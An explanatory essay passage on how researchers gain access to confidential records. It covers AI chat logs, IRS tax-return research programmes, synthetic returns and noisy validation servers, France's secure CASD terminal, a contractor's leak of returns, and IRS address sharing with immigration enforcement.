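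Output checking would work for counts but not for text. When a GP diagnoses epilepsy, the practice's software stores a code, and a program can count the patients who have it. A conversation has no such code until a model reads and labels it. A table of those labels can go through the same checks as a table of diagnoses, although it will include the model's mistakes. The checks also have to count people rather than accounts, because otherwise fake chats could defeat them, as they did in the copy of Clio.

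No simple rule can determine whether a sentence is safe to release. "My wife is a patient on the ward where I work nights" contains no name or number, but a colleague might recognise the writer at once. A person could review 200 quotations for a report in an afternoon, but reviewing 20 million conversations at a minute each would take about 200 working years. UK Biobank avoids much of this problem by not giving researchers the unedited free text in medical records. If an AI company withheld the text of its chat logs, outsiders would have little left to inspect.

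A trained AI model is another result that is hard to check. UK Biobank's committee warned that a model trained on participants' records might reproduce them later, and a checker can't find those records by looking for small numbers, as they would in a table.

AI companies also lack an outside body that approves research on their logs. Clifton Rise Family Practice's *The NHS OpenSAFELY Data Analytics Service* tells patients that OpenSAFELY studies follow national standards for ethical review, and the European access bodies will be able to approve a study that a hospital would rather refuse. UK Biobank is closer to the AI companies, because its own Access Committee reviews applications and researchers don't need separate ethics approval. But an AI company has more reason than UK Biobank to refuse a study, because the results could embarrass it, for example by showing that ChatGPT gives bad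 advice about epilepsy drugs. In Europe, the Digital Services Act lets a regulator decide instead, but only for research on systemic risks.

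## How researchers study tax records

Unlike OpenSAFELY's users, who see only results, outsiders who study individual tax returns in the United States usually see the records themselves. They first have to become unpaid staff of the tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), or get clearance to work in a supervised government centre.

### A rule of secrecy with exceptions

Section 6103 of the U.S. tax code, *Confidentiality and disclosure of returns and return information*, makes tax returns confidential "except as authorized by this title". The rule binds IRS employees, other federal staff, and the state officials and others who receive returns under one of its exceptions. An official can therefore share a return only if a clause permits it.

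Some researchers study tax records through the IRS's Joint Statistical Research Program. Under the *2026 Joint Statistical Research Program Call for Proposals* (2026), outsiders who need the records must be US citizens and pass a background check. They work as unpaid IRS employees for up to two years at a time, with the same duty of secrecy as the agency's other staff. An IRS employee extracts the data for each project, and the researchers can open it only on IRS equipment.

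The IRS reviews every paper before publication to protect taxpayers and its own confidential processes, and to check that the work stayed within the approved proposal. It promises not to "censor or veto" findings. But each project must serve tax administration, so the agency has a lot of say over which questions outsiders can ask.

The other main route goes through the Census Bureau, which receives some tax data for its statistics. A notice in the Federal Register (2024) describes the strict security rules that the IRS attaches to this data. Approved researchers can study data that combines tax and census records in Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, which work much like OpenAI's review room. Clearance can take several months, and the nearest centre may be far away. It was 417 miles away for one researcher on *A Feasibility Study of Differentially Private Summary Statistics and Regression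 Analyses* (Barrientos, Williams and colleagues, 2021).

### Who gets in

Economists have used tax returns to produce influential research. In 2014, Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff published a study that linked school records to tax records for more than a million children. They estimated that replacing one of the worst 5% of teachers with an average one would raise the present value of a single class's combined lifetime income by about $250,000. The IRS already had records of the pupils' later earnings, which would have been hard to collect by survey for so many people.

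The three economists worked at Harvard and Columbia. Barrientos and colleagues cite this research to show what tax data makes possible, but note that only certain government agencies and a very small number of outside researchers have full access. The joint programme is somewhat broader than that suggests, with almost 100 projects since 2012 and researchers from about 70 institutions, according to Johnson in *Losing The SOI Joint Statistical Research Program Would Harm Tax Administration*. Even so, the 2018 list in the IRS's *2025 Joint Statistical Research Program application window postponed* includes six people from the University of Michigan alone.

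Before 2026 the IRS had invited proposals in only five years: 2012, 2014, 2016, 2018 and 2023. It postponed the 2025 round because it had too few staff. Johnson explains that a federal hiring freeze also kept out researchers whose projects the IRS had already approved, since they would have joined as employees. Hiring outside researchers gives the agency strong legal authority over them, but in this case it also allowed a staffing policy to stop the research.

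The programme reopened in September 2026. By the end of October, the IRS listed 242 applications, including some from earlier rounds. It had approved 34, refused 143 and was still considering 65, so about one in five decided applications had succeeded. One pending study is about the long-run effects of school spending in Michigan, so applicants seem to read "tax administration" broadly.

### Artificial tax returns

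For decades the IRS also released an altered sample of about 200,000 returns each year. The agency removed names and addresses, rounded or swapped some values, and blended the most extreme returns into a few composite records. As re-identifying taxpayers became easier, it distorted the file more and more. Burman, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Privacy and Expanding Access in a Modern Administrative Tax Data System*, report that the 2015 file will be the last.

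The Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, is helping the IRS to replace it with synthetic returns, which describe people who do not exist. A program fills in an artificial return one column at a time. Suppose it has already created a married couple over 65 with $45,000 in wages, and now needs a figure for their dividends:

1. It sorts the real returns into groups that resemble each other on the columns it has already filled, and finds the group that fits this couple.
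2. It picks a dividend figure at random from that group.
3. It adds noise so that the figure doesn't exactly match a real one. It adds more noise where there are few real returns, such as among people with enormous capital gains.
4. It moves to the next column, and now takes the couple's dividends into account as well.

Burman (2024) reports that a synthetic file for 2012 closely matched the real totals and averages and was about as good overall as the traditional file. Synthetic returns can also include details that the traditional file left out, such as the taxpayer's state.

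Synthetic tax records work badly for some of the questions economists care about most. If a tax credit ends at an income of $50,000, many people may report $49,900. That cluster just below the limit is good evidence that people adjust their income to get the credit, but generating synthetic records would smooth it out. Synthetic records are also poorly suited to following the same taxpayer from year to year, and synthetic corporate returns would need a great deal of noise because one or two firms dominate some industries.

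### Running code on the real returns

The Urban Institute's second project, a validation server, is meant for questions that researchers can't answer with synthetic returns. A researcher writes and tests her code on the synthetic returns, then submits it to the server. The server runs the code on the real returns, which she never sees, and sends back a table of results with noise added.

This design is close to OpenSAFELY's, with two important differences. First, the artificial returns resemble real ones, so a researcher can get a rough idea of the answer before submitting anything. Second, adding noise to the results replaces most of the manual checking, which is slow and can miss things. Each researcher has a privacy budget and decides how to use it, perhaps on three precise results or thirty rough ones. Someone who ran hundreds of analyses to keep the best one would soon use it up.

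The server sets the amount of noise by measuring how much any single return in the data could change the result. Formal differential privacy also has to account for returns that could have been in the data but aren't. The server's method requires less noise, but it doesn't offer the formal guarantee, because the amount of noise itself depends on confidential data. If the noise in a county's average income suddenly doubled, someone might guess that a very rich person had moved in.

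The Urban Institute finished a prototype validation server in February 2024, using public survey data instead of tax returns. By the end of October 2026, the IRS's list included a proposal to pilot a validation server in a study of a tax credit for retirement savings. The agency had apparently not yet decided on the proposal.

### How accurate the noisy results were

Barrientos and colleagues tested the stricter approach, differential privacy, on analyses of the kind tax researchers run. They used the IRS's altered public file for 2012, which has 172,415 records, and repeated each analysis 100 times with fresh noise. The table gives typical errors for some of the better methods. For regressions, which estimate how one factor varies with another while holding other factors fixed, it shows how often the noisy result led to the same conclusion as the result without noise.

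| Analysis | Epsilon of 1 | Epsilon of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of returns below an income cut-off: largest error, as a share of all returns | 0.36% | 0.08% |
| Incomes that divide filers into tenths: average error | $34 | $35 |
| Average income: width of the margin of error, compared with no noise | 1.02 times | 1.00 times |
| Regression: runs that led to the same conclusion | 9% at most | 46% at most |

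The simple statistics remained very accurate. Even with an epsilon of 0.1, the incomes that divide filers into tenths were typically off by only $384. A newspaper reporting the income needed to be in the top 10% would not notice the noise.

The noisy regressions mostly failed to reproduce the original conclusions. A noisy estimate had to have the same sign as the original, match it on whether the effect was statistically significant, and have an overlapping margin of error. In one case, the original estimate for people aged 65 or over was −3.16. With an epsilon of 1, 90% of the noisy estimates fell between −29.8 and 27.4, so an economist could easily have reported a large effect in the wrong direction.

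One reason is that a regression has to divide the privacy budget among many totals. With five coefficients, it has to split the budget 21 ways. Another is that incomes are so unequal that noise large enough to hide the richest person obscures the data on everyone else.

Results on confidential returns could be worse, because the public file already lacked the most extreme incomes and the researchers set the noise using the highest and lowest values in the data, which a real user would not know. They could also be better, because a server could draw on many more returns, so the same noise would matter less. Burman and colleagues expect their looser method to produce regressions good enough for academic journals. That seems plausible, but a test on survey data can't establish it for tax returns.

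### France's remote terminal

France lets researchers work with individual tax records without joining the tax agency or travelling to a centre. The Centre d'accès sécurisé aux données (CASD), a public body, installs a dedicated terminal at the researcher's institution. Researchers log in with a card and fingerprint and see the screen of a machine at CASD, where the records stay. They can't print, copy files or connect the terminal to the internet, and CASD checks their results before releasing them. A committee on statistical confidentiality reviews each project, and the ministry responsible for the budget must agree to share tax data.

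This is much more useful to an economist who needs regressions than a server that returns noisy tables. She can look through the records, find mistakes in a column and correct for them, and her estimates contain no added noise. But CASD has to trust her more, because she could photograph the screen or write down a neighbour's income, although copying thousands of records that way would take a very long time.

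### The contractor who leaked returns

Charles Littlejohn took a job as an IRS consultant in 2017 to steal Donald Trump's tax returns, according to the court opinion quoted in Stoll (2026), *Appeals Court Affirms 5-Year Prison Term for Source who Leaked Tax Info*. The Justice Department's *Former IRS Contractor Sentenced for Disclosing Tax Return Information to News Organizations* describes how he searched an IRS database in broad terms to hide what he was looking for. Because the agency watched for large downloads and uploads, he sent the files to a private website, then saved them on his own devices, including an iPod.

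In 2019 he gave Trump's returns to *The New York Times*. The next summer he took the records of about 7,600 of the wealthiest Americans and 600 entities and gave them to ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, which published nearly 50 articles using the data. He pleaded guilty, and in January 2024 a judge sentenced him to the maximum of five years in prison. An appeals court upheld the sentence on July 17, 2026, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *IRS consultant charged with leaking tax returns to two news outlets*. Senator Rick Scott, whose returns he also leaked, is suing the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton for negligence, according to Law360's *Sen. Scott Can Trim Booz Allen Tax Info Leak Suit, Judge Says*.

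This happened because the IRS gave access to Littlejohn, who intended to abuse it, and nobody stopped him in time. Hiding small counts in published tables or adding noise to them would have made no difference, because he took the returns themselves and didn't submit a table for approval. The threat of prison also failed to deter him.

Tighter access might have limited Littlejohn's leak. Researchers in the joint programme get an extract made for one project, whereas he could search a database that contained the president's returns. A terminal like CASD's would have blocked his uploads. He could still have photographed the president's returns, but probably not the records of 7,600 people.

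### Addresses for immigration enforcement

In the dispute over immigration, the IRS itself gave Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) about 47,000 taxpayers' addresses (Mark 2026, *US Appeal Court rules that the IRS "unlawfully" shared 47,000 taxpayers' addresses*). The Treasury, which oversees the IRS, had agreed in April 2025 to let ICE request the addresses of people ICE was investigating. Section 6103 has an exception for criminal investigations unrelated to tax, but the investigating agency must first supply the person's name and address.

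In May 2025, a federal judge declined to block the IRS's agreement to share data with ICE because, as written, it followed the exception. Another judge blocked the sharing that November after examining how the IRS was carrying out the agreement. She later found that the IRS had broken the law more than 40,000 times, according to a Courthouse News report quoted in the forum post *DC Circuit Rules IRS Data Sharing Plan with ICE Unlawful* (lamplighter, 2026). Some of ICE's requests had random numbers in place of a zip code.

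On September 8, 2026, a federal appeals court unanimously upheld the November order (Bramwell 2026, *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*). The court found that the sharing probably violates the law (Law360, *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing*). The order is preliminary, so the case is not over.

An exception for investigating particular suspects doesn't justify looking up tens of thousands of people in bulk, though the government can fairly say that Congress wrote the exception so that investigators could use tax records. Requiring a real address is one way to distinguish investigations of particular suspects from bulk lookups.

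Littlejohn broke his employer's rules, but in this case the agency itself changed what it used the records for. People had given the IRS their addresses so that it could collect tax and send refunds. Anonymising the data that researchers receive could not have protected them, because the IRS needs to know who its taxpayers are and keeps the original records. Only limits on how the agency may use those records, and courts willing to enforce them, could protect them. ChatGPT users' conversations were also put to a new use, though a milder one, when they became evidence in a copyright case.

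Using tax records for a new purpose can also make them less complete. Suppose 1,000 people in a town file returns, with an average income of $40,000, and 100 of them, who earn $20,000 each, stop filing because they fear deportation. The average income on the remaining returns rises to about $42,200, even though no one's income has changed. Researchers would need to know how many people had stopped filing to correct for this. The IRS lists a study of immigration policy and Hispanic people's engagement with the tax system among the applications it refused, apparently from the 2023 round, before the dispute began.
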